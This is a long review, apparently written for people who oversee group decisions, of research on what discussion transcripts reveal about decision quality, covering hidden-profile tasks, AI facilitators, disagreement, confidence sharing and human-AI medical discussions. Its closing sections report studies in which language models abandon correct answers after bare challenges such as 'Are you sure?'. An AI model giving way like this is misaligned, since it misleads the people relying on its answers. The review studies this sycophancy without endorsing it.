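Whole-group AI facilitation reduced vague contributions by 35%, but neither kind of facilitation significantly changed the number of specific ones. Messages agreeing with a choice rose by almost 60% with both kinds, but this is hard to separate from the outcome because a group counted as successful only if all three members voted for A. Both kinds also raised the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate more than fourfold, so part of the gain in success may have come from groups that would otherwise have split.

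The summaries may explain why private facilitation worked. GPT-5 was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings the group had found for each candidate, and participants knew that the candidate with the most was the right answer. Each summary therefore showed which candidate was ahead so far, and nearly every participant with an AI received at least one. Córdova and colleagues suggest instead that a private facilitator may lead members to take facts against their first choice more seriously. The experiment did not test the kinds of message separately, so it can't show which explanation is right.

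All these results compare conditions. Córdova and colleagues do not test whether any type of message predicted success among groups in the same condition, but they do report how many members of each group had seen enough to identify A. A member had seen enough if A had the most exceptional ratings among the facts that member had read or that had come up in the chat. The table compares groups in which all three members had seen enough with the rest.

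| Condition | Correct when all three members had seen enough | Correct in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| AI writes privately | 10 of 12 (83%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| AI writes to the group | 13 of 19 (68%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |

The better-informed groups did better in every condition. The number of members who had seen enough predicted success with an AUC of about 0.71 without an AI, 0.65 with private facilitation and 0.61 with whole-group facilitation. This predictor is useful but far from decisive, and measuring it requires more knowledge than an overseer would normally have. Even with all the facts they needed, 14 of 46 groups failed to agree on A.

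In 19 groups, no member ended up with a clear reason to choose A, although one member of each had started with one. This member saw three exceptional ratings for A, two for C and one for B. If a colleague mentioned that C was also exceptional for research coverage, A and C were tied. Sharing one true private fact could therefore weaken the case for the right answer, even though it would count as an improvement in a simple tally of shared facts.

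Alsobay and colleagues found a larger rise in sharing but no gain in accuracy. Their groups of five had ten minutes to choose a host city with no facilitator, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or a facilitator based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The AI wrote to the group every 90 seconds. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with an AI, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. The human facilitator and the reminder did not improve accuracy either. The best city was chosen by 30% of the groups with a human facilitator and 21% of those with the reminder, and the differences among the four conditions were not statistically significant.

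Too little sharing explains only some of these failures. Alsobay and colleagues worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the favourable and unfavourable facts raised in its own discussion. The best city would have won in 60% of the groups without a facilitator and 63% of those with an AI facilitator, about two to three times as often as it did. Many groups therefore chose another city even though their members had shared enough facts to identify the best one.

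The balance of the facts did predict the choice. Each additional point in the best city's favour went with 48% higher odds of choosing it over the runner-up, and each additional point in the runner-up's favour went with 52% lower odds. Facts about the runner-up, which every member had initially preferred, therefore predicted the choice more strongly. An overseer could learn more from which options the facts support than from the number of facts.

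One experiment suggests that drawing out information may even harm group decisions. In *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, a Taiwanese master's thesis, Hsu (2026) put three people and an AI agent in a LINE chat to solve a hidden-profile task. Depending on the condition, the agent asked members for information, summarised what they had said, did both, or stayed out of the discussion. Groups in which the agent stayed out made the most accurate decisions. Asking questions significantly increased the disclosure of private information but lowered the quality of decisions, which Hsu attributes to the mental load of handling more facts without help in combining them. The decline was smaller when the agent also summarised. Hsu lists the influence of members who preferred the right option from the start as a limitation, so the ranking of the conditions needs replication.

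Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement between Córdova and Alsobay. Córdova's participants knew the exact rule for the right answer and earned a bonus for applying it, so once the facts were shared, they could find the answer by counting. Alsobay's participants had to decide how much a confusing city layout mattered compared with friendly residents, and received a flat payment. They also all started out favouring the same wrong city. The facilitators differed too, in their timing and in whether they argued for alternatives (Córdova's did), and neither experiment isolates any of these factors. Most plausibly, bringing out private facts helps when members can recognise which answer the facts support, and helps much less when they have to weigh the facts against a preference they already hold.

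### Counting private facts without an answer key

The experimenters could count private facts because they had handed them out, and having a complete list of facts makes the counting easy to automate. Alsobay and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 30 facts about the cities and had it mark where each one came up. It matched the human coders exactly on 95% of 272 test messages, and the mismatches were all indirect mentions that it had missed.

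An overseer rarely has such a list. One who did, and who also knew how much each fact mattered, could often work out the best answer without reading the discussion. An overseer is more likely to know which topics each member is informed about. The whole-group facilitator in Córdova's experiment had a list of these topics, which showed who held the information on funding but not what that information was. In a real hiring committee, an overseer might know that one member had called the referees and another had read the publications. If the discussion ends without anyone mentioning the references, the overseer has a reason to check the decision, whichever candidate won.

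When a member is an AI, logs can supply part of what is missing from the transcript, because software can record a language model's entire input, including instructions, documents and search results. Alsobay and colleagues published every request their system sent to the facilitator and every response, so readers can confirm that the facilitator saw only the chat and some general information about the meeting. The same kind of log would show what an AI member with its own documents could have contributed. An overseer could compare that log with the transcript to check whether the AI left out anything important.

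This works only if the log is complete and the overseer has permission to read it. Someone also has to turn the documents into a list of relevant facts, a step that Alsobay's test of GPT-4o did not include. A fact in the AI's input is private only if nobody else had it, so the overseer also needs to know what the people had read. Experimenters can control who receives which facts. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) used parallel puzzles for its AI and human tests and gave each team member eight clues per puzzle, half of them private. Outside the laboratory, members could each write down what they know before the discussion starts. Logs also don't list what a model learned in training, which may be the source of much of its relevant knowledge.

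Private messages are another reason to keep logs. When the AI in Córdova's experiment wrote to members individually, its summaries and arguments did not appear in the group chat. An overseer who read only that chat would have seen people change their minds without seeing the messages that may have persuaded them.

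## Disagreement, criticism and early agreement

Members who know different things often begin by preferring different answers. An overseer can sometimes see this disagreement in a transcript, so it is easier to use as a marker than the sharing of private information. Groups that start with different answers and discuss several of them tend to gain more from discussion. Open conflict is less strongly and less consistently linked to good decisions, and unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears to be.

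### What counts as disagreement

A coder who looks for disagreement in a transcript could be looking for any of these:

- Different starting answers: one member of a Wason group begins with A and 4, another with A alone.
- Explicit objection: a member rejects what somebody else has said, as in "no, the 4 can't break the rule".
- Naming drawbacks: a member points out a weakness in the option the group favours. The member may favour it too, so this needn't involve an opponent.
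- Personal conflict: members criticise each other instead of the answers, as in "you never listen".

Starting answers are the easiest to record if members vote before they talk, because a program can count the distinct votes. Without a vote, the coder must rely on the first answer each member states. This will miss some disagreement, since a person who has just read two messages in favour of A and 4 may not mention that they chose something else. To record drawbacks, the coder must first work out which option the group favours at that moment. Personal conflict depends on tone, which is hard to judge in a chat log, and most research on it uses questionnaires.

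Explicit objections are rare. Karadzhov and colleagues had every message in the 500 DeliData discussions labelled by its role. Of 14,003 messages, 2,048 expressed agreement and only 111 expressed disagreement, so at least 389 discussions contained no message labelled as disagreement. The count is low partly because any message that gives a reason is labelled "reasoning", even if it also disagrees. For example, "I don't think so, because consonants don't matter" would not count as disagreement. An overseer who searched only for objections without reasons would miss much of the criticism. Coders agreed fairly well on these roles (a kappa of 0.71) but less well on finer labels (0.53 on average), one of which marks suggestions to consider the opposite choice.

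### Starting with different answers

Stasser and Titus found that groups split between two wrong candidates did not solve more hidden profiles than groups without a split. In the groups without a split, all four members received information favouring the same wrong candidate. In the split groups, two members' information favoured one wrong candidate and the other two members' information favoured another. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, report that 12% of the split groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups without a split. Stasser and Titus had expected the split groups to share more information and so solve more hidden profiles.

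A 2002 experiment by an overlapping team seemed to show the opposite. Groups of three chose among three options. Half of the groups solved the problem when each member initially preferred a different option, compared with 5% when two members agreed and the third did not, and none when all three agreed. But when each option has a supporter, one member must already prefer the right one, and that member's presence, rather than the disagreement, could explain those groups' success.

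To separate the two explanations, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates, one clearly best and the other three equally attractive. With three inferior candidates, all the members of a group could disagree and all be wrong. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences found it significantly more often, even when nobody had preferred the best candidate at the start, and did better still when one member had. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed.

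Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to more intense discussion. Members who disagree have to argue, which brings out more information, whereas members who all prefer the same candidate can settle the matter before anyone mentions the facts that would change their minds. A smaller part of the benefit came from less bias towards shared facts and towards facts that supported members' first preferences. Klocke (2007, *Decision Making in Small Groups*) adds in a review passage that the groups in this experiment that introduced and repeated more information were more likely to find the right answer.

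This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment varied the members' starting preferences. A unanimous first vote is a warning mainly when each member has seen a different part of the evidence, as in a hidden-profile task, which is designed so that members who agree at the start are wrong. On an ordinary question, three people who independently reach the same answer are more likely to be right than three who reach different ones.

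Starting differences also predicted improvement in the Wason task, where everybody sees the same cards. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, counted the distinct answers that members of each DeliData group submitted before talking. Groups with more distinct answers gained more from discussion (p = 0.001). Whether any member started with the right answer was a weaker predictor and not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Larger groups also gained more, but group size added nothing to the prediction once the number of distinct answers was known.

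Because the outcome here is gain, groups with poorer starting answers have more room to improve. Karadzhov and colleagues repeated their analyses without the nine groups in which more than half of the members had started with the right answer, and the results held. That check removes groups that could hardly improve, but differences in starting scores among the remaining 491 could still explain part of the result.

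### Discussing more than one answer

In the same analysis, a program also recorded which cards each message mentioned and treated them as the solution under discussion. It then counted the distinct solutions and distinct "transitions" in each transcript. A transition is a sequence of three consecutive solutions, such as A and 4, then all four cards, then A and 7. It is circular if the first and third solutions are the same but the second is different, and stuck if all three are the same.

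| Marker | Correlation with gain from discussion |
|---|---|
| Distinct solutions discussed | 0.28 |
| Distinct transitions | 0.22 |
| Circular transitions | 0.19 |
| Number of messages | 0.10 |
| Stuck transitions | 0.02 |

All of these correlations except the one for stuck transitions are statistically significant. If half the groups discussed many solutions and half had a large gain, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that 64% of the groups with many solutions had a large gain, compared with 36% of the others. The number of solutions predicts gains much better than the length of the discussion does. Returning to an earlier answer does not predict smaller gains, perhaps because groups that do so have tested an alternative and rejected it.

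Part of the 0.28 correlation is probably automatic. A group whose members all start with A and 4 cannot reach A and 7 through discussion unless somebody mentions a second solution, whereas a group that never changes its mind need only mention one. Moving towards the right answer therefore increases the number of solutions mentioned, so making a group list more solutions would probably help less than the correlation implies. The analysis was observational, and Karadzhov and colleagues suspect that the influence runs in both directions.

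Members can widen a discussion by asking questions. The DeliData coders marked a message as "probing" if it invited discussion without adding new information, as in "why did you think it wasn't 8?". The number of probing messages correlated with the number of distinct solutions discussed (0.34). The correlation was stronger for questions about reasons (0.41) than for questions about which solution to choose (0.26). Discussion length can't fully explain these correlations. Longer discussions contain more questions and more solutions, but messages that only managed the conversation, such as "let's discuss our initial solutions", had a correlation of almost 0.

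An often-quoted comparison in the original DeliData paper is weaker evidence than it appears. In 43.8% of the groups where someone had the right answer after discussion, no member had started with it. In these groups, 17.3% of messages were probing and 43.8% gave reasons, compared with 14.4% and 37.8% in groups where at least one member had started with the right answer.

Karadzhov and colleagues take this as a sign that people deliberate more actively when they have to discover the solution. That seems plausible, but neither set is made up of groups that failed, so the comparison can't show that probing predicts success. When someone already knows the answer, the others may have less to ask about. The difference is also small, at less than one extra probing message in a discussion of average length (28 messages).

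### Criticism of options and conflict between members

Communication researchers have asked more directly which kinds of talk lead to good decisions. According to the functional theory of group decision-making, a group decides well if its members do certain things in discussion, such as analysing the problem, agreeing on what a good solution must achieve, and weighing the good and bad consequences of each option. In a 2001 meta-analysis of this research, Orlitzky and Hirokawa found that weighing the negative consequences of options was the strongest predictor of good decisions, ahead of analysing the problem and setting criteria.

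This supports looking for named drawbacks as well as open arguments. If a committee has chosen a supplier and nobody has mentioned anything that could go wrong with it, an overseer can notice the omission without knowing which supplier is best. Klocke describes a study by Tasa and Whyte (2005) that also supports this approach. Outside observers rated how carefully groups of business students worked through a management simulation, and the more careful groups performed better. The rating combined considering benefits and risks with other things, including setting goals and generating alternatives, so we can't tell how much the attention to risks contributed. But outside observers are closer to an overseer's position than group members filling in a questionnaire.

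Research on conflict in teams has mostly used such questionnaires, and its results are less encouraging. De Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, distinguishes task conflict, or disagreement about the content and outcome of the work, from relationship conflict, which is about personalities and values. A third type, process conflict, is about practical arrangements such as who does what. Task conflict could improve decisions by preventing premature agreement and making members examine each other's ideas. It could also harm decisions, because arguments take up attention and people may hear a challenge to their idea as an attack on their competence.

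Three meta-analyses have examined which effect is stronger. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction*, found that both task and relationship conflict correlated with worse performance, contrary to textbooks of the time. The correlation for task conflict was −0.23. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, drew on more than 80 new studies and found almost no overall relation between task conflict and performance (−0.01), though relationship and process conflict still correlated with worse outcomes. The largest of the three, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* by Yuan, Yin and Sun, reports a correlation of −0.09 from 211 samples on task conflict.

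The correlations behind these averages vary widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the true correlation for task conflict lies between −0.48 and 0.30. So an overseer who knew only that a team had argued about its work could not tell whether that made success more or less likely.

The outcome that researchers measured explains some of the variation. De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict had a more favourable relation to decision quality or financial results than to overall performance. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer data. Task conflict had a correlation of 0.19 with decision quality and −0.21 with overall team effectiveness, and the gap remained when they controlled for other differences between the studies. But the 0.19 comes from only eight samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.67. Task conflict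 therefore looks less harmful to decisions than to overall team effectiveness, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it improves decisions.

The meta-analyses also differ on which kind of work conflict harms most. De Dreu and Weingart found that conflict was more harmful in complex work, a category that included decision-making, than in routine production. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict did the most damage in production and service teams. In all three analyses, task conflict was associated with worse results when it occurred together with relationship conflict. An argument about the answer is therefore more worrying for an overseer if the members have also begun to argue about each other.

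None of this directly tests a transcript marker. Yuan and colleagues counted only conflict that members reported themselves and excluded studies in which observers rated it. As with ratings of communication quality, members' knowledge of how the team is doing may influence their answers, and two results are consistent with this. The relation between task conflict and performance was more negative when members rated their own team's performance, and also when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time rather than performance later. Members also may not count a calm remark such as "the second supplier has missed two deadlines" as conflict, although it is the kind of criticism an overseer should hope to find.

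### When everyone agrees

In the 500 DeliData discussions, groups whose members agreed more at the end tended to improve more. Karadzhov and colleagues report a Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation, of 0.36 between the members' final agreement and their gain. This does not conflict with the benefit of discussing several solutions, since a group can consider three answers and then agree on one. Finding the correct answer can also lead members to agree.

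A group can make a large gain and still reach a wrong answer. Shao checked the agreed answers in 100 of these groups. In 11 groups, all members ended with the right pair of cards, and in 13, they all ended with the same wrong answer, so a unanimous answer was right 46% of the time. That is somewhat better than the 33% of participants in the whole corpus who were right after discussion, but with only 24 unanimous groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 65%.

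The number of groups that count as unanimous depends heavily on the scoring rule. DeliData records each participant's latest choice of cards, even if that person took no part in the discussion. About a fifth of participants never posted a message. If three members agree on A and 7 but a silent fourth still has A and 4 on record, the group has no consensus. When everyone's latest choice counts, 24% of the 100 groups were unanimous. The figure rises to 57% if only people who posted at least one message count. It is 52% based on the answers people submitted, and 51% among the 45 groups in which everyone posted.

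Shao's split into 11 right and 13 wrong answers comes from the strictest rule. An overseer faces the same choice about how to count a committee member who says nothing. Treating silence as agreement would make many groups look unanimous when nobody has asked the quiet members what they think. The safest remedy is to have each member submit a final answer separately.

Shao mainly wanted to find out whether AI agents reach agreement the way human groups do. Each agent took one participant's place and was told to defend that person's starting answer. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in either ordinary chat mode or reasoning mode. To test whether they were relying on a famous puzzle's known solution, Shao also ran a version with the same logic that replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle. Agents running on a second model, Qwen3-14B, discussed only the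 original puzzle. The last column of the table gives the share of unanimous answers that were right.

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, original puzzle | 11% | 13% | 46% |
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54% | 32% | 63% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84% | 12% | 88% |
| Qwen3-14B, original puzzle | 24% | 42% | 36% |
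| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% | 25% |

The AI groups agreed far more often than the human groups, and silent members in the human groups don't fully explain the difference. Among the 45 groups in which every person had posted, 51% were unanimous, compared with 85% of their replays in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. The agents also agreed about as often when Shao made every discussion run to its full length, so stopping early did not cause the difference.

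In reasoning mode, the agents agreed in 96% of groups on the original puzzle and 99% on the reworded one. Their unanimous answers were right 88% of the time on the original puzzle and 25% on the reworded one. Because the agents agreed in almost every group, an overseer who saw only that they had agreed could not have told right answers from wrong ones. The reworded rule was less natural than the original, which may have made the puzzle harder, but overseers most need help with harder questions.

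One of Shao's checks suggests that agreement is a better sign of a correct answer when agents work separately. On the original puzzle, some agents worked through the same number of turns without seeing each other's messages. In chat mode, only 31% of these groups gave identical answers, but 85% of those answers were right. When the agents could read each other's messages, 87% of groups were unanimous, but only 63% of their unanimous answers were right. Discussion increased agreement on the right answer, but it increased agreement on wrong answers proportionally far more, from about 5% of groups to 32%. In reasoning mode, all the unanimous answers were right when agents worked separately, compared with 88% when they could read each other's messages.

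Agreement before members influence each other therefore better predicts a correct answer than agreement afterwards, at least for these agents on this puzzle. An overseer could record both kinds by asking every member, human or AI, for an answer before the discussion starts. But agents that run on the same model may share mistakes, so even their separate answers are not fully independent. Shao's groups were either all human or all AI, and the check did not include the reworded puzzle.

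The speed of agreement is also hard to interpret. In reasoning mode, 76% of groups had shared a single answer at some point by the second round of the original puzzle, compared with 27% in chat mode, and the faster groups were more accurate. But in hidden-profile tasks, groups that exchange preferences before facts usually miss the best option. How to interpret quick agreement depends on whether the members already have the information they need. Among three people who have each read the whole file, it may mean that the question was easy. But if each has read only a third of the file, they have agreed before learning what the others know, and an overseer should check their answer.

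### Agreement under pressure

Members may also agree because they are afraid to object. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could help. They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The junior also believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay. Every group held one discussion without an AI and one with an AI that posted a counterargument every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

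The experiment could not measure correctness because neither of its tasks (promoting a team leader and choosing a contractor) had a right answer. Lee and colleagues measured how much people wrote and how they felt about the discussion. Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome when the AI only posted its own counterarguments. Those who could send private objections felt less safe, with an average rating of 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 for juniors in discussions without an AI. Some had watched the seniors ignore their reworded objections. One senior explained that the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. Across the experiment, the final decision followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

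These transcripts would mislead an overseer who only counted objections. The AI posted counterarguments on a schedule, whether or not the group had overlooked anything, so their number was no measure of the discussion's quality. The reworded messages expressed a real person's disagreement, but the group chat attributed them to the AI, so the only human dissenter could appear to have said little against the majority. An overseer would need to know who each objection originally came from and check whether anyone answered it.

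## Stated doubt, changes of mind and admitted error

A group that starts divided can reach consensus only if some members change their minds. Whether this helps or harms the group's judgment depends on whether those members were right to begin with. Members often can't prove who is right, so they rely partly on how sure each one sounds. An overseer can also look for doubt and changes of mind in a transcript, but these predict a correct answer only if members tend to be less sure when they are wrong.

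### How a pair can beat its better member

Suppose Ana and Ben answer 100 questions with two options each. Ana gets 80 right and Ben gets 70. They disagree on 30 questions, of which Ana gets 20 right and Ben gets 10. If they always go with Ana's answer, they score 80. If Ana says she is guessing on the 10 questions that only Ben got right, and takes his answer on those, they score 90. But if Ben sounds certain on all 30 and Ana gives way every time, they score 70. The pair can beat its better member only if the person who is wrong is unsure, says so, and yields to the one who is right.

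*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested this mechanism with a visual task. Two people watched two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

Bahrami and colleagues compared the pairs' results with four models of what partners might tell each other. Each model predicts the pair's sensitivity, meaning how quickly its answers become reliable as the patch gets easier to see, from the sensitivities of the two members, s₁ and s₂:

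- Partners share only their choices and toss a coin when they disagree: (s₁ + s₂)/2
- Partners learn who is more accurate and follow that person: max(s₁, s₂)
- Partners share their choices and how confident they are: (s₁ + s₂)/√2
- Partners share what they saw and how reliable it was: √(s₁² + s₂²)

Only the third model, confidence sharing, fitted all the results. It predicts that two members who each have a sensitivity of 1 will have a joint sensitivity of 1.41, much better than either alone. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, it predicts 0.92, which is worse than the better member alone. This is because the pair in effect adds up the two members' confidence, and the weaker member's confidence contributes as much noise as the stronger member's but less information. The model predicts that a pair will do worse than its better member if the weaker member's sensitivity is below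 about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger member's.

Fifteen pairs whose members had similar abilities did better than their stronger member alone. In a second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one member's display. On average, the pairs then did no better than the stronger member, and they did worse in most cases where the weaker member's sensitivity was below 40% of the stronger member's.

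Two more experiments showed that the advantage came from talking. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their more sensitive member, even though they learned after every trial who had been right. Pairs who could talk did better than their more sensitive member even without this feedback. An overseer who reads that one partner persuaded the other also needs to know whether the two are about equally good at the task, which the transcript may not show.

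Partners also have to understand each other's expressions of confidence. Fusaroli and Tylén (2015), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, give the example of one person who is "almost sure" about one option while the other "thinks" it could be a different one. It is hard to tell which of them is more certain. In *Coming to Terms*, Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) found that pairs did better on a perceptual task when they converged on vocabulary suited to it, but not when they copied more of each other's language in general.

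Shared vocabulary may be a sign of good coordination rather than its cause. Fusaroli and Tylén analysed recordings of the same kind of task and found that patterns spanning both speakers' turns, such as one person giving information and the other then deciding, best predicted performance. Measures of how much the partners copied each other did not improve the prediction.

### When the wrong person is surer

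Sharing confidence fails when confidence doesn't track accuracy, which is common. Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017), in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, studied this with StreetCrowd, a game in which teams guess where a street-level photograph was taken. Before the team chat, each player estimated how precise their own guess was, for instance whether they had found the right continent or country. More than half misjudged it, although confidence and accuracy were still correlated (0.46).

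In 227 teams, the least accurate player was more confident than the most accurate one. In 37% of these teams, the team's guess was further from the true location than its members' average guess, compared with 26% of the other teams. When two players were equally accurate, the team's guess tended to be closer to the more confident player's.

An overseer would have trouble judging this confidence from the chat. Fu and colleagues trained a program to tell which of two equally accurate teammates was more confident. It was right 58% of the time when it used their choice of words and 60% when it used the number of ideas each player introduced, where guessing would give 50%. Less confident players asked more questions and wrote "guess" and "could" more often. But "might", "probably" and "maybe" were more typical of the confident players, who may have used them to persuade politely. A count of hedging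 words would therefore partly measure politeness. It is safer to ask every member for a confidence rating before the discussion starts.

### Medical students and an AI

Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, collected such ratings from groups that included an AI. They asked medical students 50 four-option multiple-choice questions on paediatrics. The students answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could then discuss any question in a chat with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, before answering again. To estimate the AI's confidence, Sheffer and colleagues asked it each question ten more times and counted how often it repeated the answer it had given in the chat.

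Thirty students each discussed questions with an AI. On those questions, the more accurate partner in each pair improved from 76.8% to 82.7% correct, and the less accurate partner from 52.6% to 81.5%. The AI was the more accurate partner in 26 of the 30 pairs. The less accurate partner's large gain is unsurprising, since copying the other partner's answers would have brought it to about 77%. The more accurate partner's gain is more interesting, because it had to pick up right answers from a partner that was wrong more often.

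Pairs of AIs did not gain in this way. Sheffer and colleagues paired Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, on 200 medical questions. After discussion, the more accurate model fell from 80.3% to 77.7% correct, while the less accurate one rose from 71.9% to 78.0%. Groups of three students did gain, from 75.4% to 85.2% on internal medicine questions.

The gains in the human-AI experiment are hard to interpret, partly because the students chose which questions to discuss and picked hard ones. They discussed 562 of 1,550 possible cases, and 53.7% of their initial answers in those cases were right. In another 774 cases, they saw the AI's answer without really discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 76.7% to 90.8%, about the same as the AI's 90.1%. So on easier questions, seeing the AI's answer went with a large improvement even without a real discussion.

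Second, GPT-4 Turbo might have improved without the student. The prompt for its first answer asked for short chat messages, while the prompt for its final answer told it to think step by step. When its confidence was low, at most four of the ten extra attempts had produced its original answer, so asking again would often have changed the answer. In the experiment with groups of three, a control group of students answered twice without discussion and barely improved (76.6% to 77.3%). Sheffer and colleagues report no similar comparison for the AI.

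### Predicting the gain before anyone speaks

Sheffer and colleagues wanted to know in advance which groups would benefit from discussion. They call their measure Potential Conversation Synergy (PCS). It is the number of percentage points that the more accurate partner would gain by taking the other's answer at exactly those confidence levels where the other is right more often:

PCS = 100 × Σ [n(c)/N] × max(0, P(c) − R(c))

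The sum runs over the confidence levels c of the more accurate partner. Among the n(c) questions that this partner answers with confidence c, R(c) is the share this partner gets right and P(c) is the share the other partner gets right. N is the total number of questions.

For example, suppose an AI and a student answer the same 50 questions. The AI is confident on 40 of them and gets 36 right, while the student gets 24 of those right. On the other 10, the AI is unsure and gets 3 right, while the student gets 6. Alone, the AI scores 39 out of 50, or 78%. If it used the student's answers on the 10 questions where it was unsure, it would score 42, or 84%, so the PCS is 6 percentage points. The student may also know the answers to some questions on which the AI is confidently wrong, but these add nothing to the PCS, because the AI's confidence doesn't distinguish them from the questions it gets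 right.

The PCS was 8.0 points for the students paired with GPT-4 Turbo, 2.9 for the groups of three students and 0 for the AI-only groups. In the human-AI pairs, the more accurate partner had low confidence on 19% of the questions and got 24.5% of these right, while the other partner got 67.0% of them right. When the two disagreed, the more accurate partner ended up with the other's answer in 47.7% of cases where its confidence was low and 8.9% of cases where it was high, so it tended to change its mind when the other partner was more likely to be right.

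PCS was a modest predictor of gain. Across all 56 groups in the four experiments, predictions based on PCS had 9% less squared error than predicting the average gain for every group. Much of this reduction may reflect differences between the experiments, which used different questions and formats. Among the human-AI pairs, gains varied no more than expected by chance given how few questions each pair discussed, so we can't tell whether PCS distinguishes better pairs from worse ones. PCS is not a marker, because calculating it requires the right answers. An overseer could estimate it only from earlier questions whose answers are now known.

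In the student groups, when one student disagreed with the other two and had rated their confidence at 5, the lone student was right in 20 of 28 cases. At every lower level of confidence, the majority was right more often. An overseer who had confidence ratings from before the discussion could therefore flag answers where the group overruled a very confident dissenter, without knowing who was right. However, 28 cases is a small sample, and Fu's players show that the most confident person can also be the least accurate.

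### Two similar conversations with opposite outcomes

Sheffer and colleagues published excerpts from four conversations, and two of them show that a change of mind can reveal little about whether the new answer is right. In the first, a student who was unsure and wrong challenged the AI. The AI conceded the point but kept its answer, which was right, and the student adopted it. In the second, the student was right, while the AI was wrong and as confident as the scale allowed. After a similar challenge, the student gave up the right answer and became more confident in the wrong one.

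An overseer would code both transcripts the same way, as a challenge, an AI that held its position and a person who deferred to it. The AI's confidence would not have revealed the mistake in the second conversation either. Sheffer and colleagues chose the excerpts as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often each outcome occurs. But an overseer who followed a rule such as "trust the answer if somebody changed their mind after a debate" would accept both answers.

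In the other two excerpts, changes of mind helped. In one, the AI was wrong and had low confidence. The student supplied a rule about prescribing for children, and the AI switched to the right answer. In the other, only one of three students was right at first. That student was also the most confident and persuaded the other two, one of whom had said "I honestly have no idea."

A second opinion could also help people decide whether to defer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from two AIs. They switched to the AIs' answer more readily when the two agreed, and their final answers were more accurate. A second opinion is less useful if the AIs make the same mistakes, as the agents in Shao's Wason groups often did.

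### Correcting an error and giving way

Error acknowledgement means a member saying that an earlier statement of theirs was wrong. It can include an explicit concession, a changed answer and a reason for the change, but any of these can occur without the others. The member may be correcting a real error or giving way, which means dropping an answer under pressure rather than for a good reason. The two can look the same in a transcript, especially when an AI is involved.

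In the first of two examples in Sheffer and colleagues' appendix, GPT-4 Turbo recommended oxygen, steroids and an inhaled drug for a baby with breathing difficulties. When a student wrote only "You're wrong," it responded with an apology and a request for the student's reasoning. The student then said that viral bronchiolitis, a lung infection, requires supportive treatment, and the AI changed its recommendation to oxygen alone.

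In the second, the question was whether a child with a stiff neck and weakness on one side of the face should have a brain scan before receiving antibiotics. The AI defended scanning first against several objections about the risk of meningitis. It changed its answer only when the student stated the opposite conclusion without adding a new reason. The appendix doesn't mark the right answers, so readers have to judge the two changes without knowing them, as an overseer would. The first change followed a specific medical reason, so it looks more like a correction, although the apology came before any reason.

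Researchers measure how often AI models change their answers under challenge by asking questions with known answers and then challenging the model, often with only "Are you sure?" *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. When the challenge was a full counterargument, *Who Flips?* (2026) found a gap of 80 percentage points between the most and the least stable of seven models.

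Challenging a model may also lead it to correct mistakes, so these figures don't show whether challenges make its answers better or worse overall. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models abandoned a right answer in 42% and 43% of cases, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5% and 14%. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models drop correct answers without correcting wrong ones.

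In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) challenged small open models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions and limited the length of their replies, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The result depended heavily on how much a model could write before it answered again.

| Model and reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
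| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
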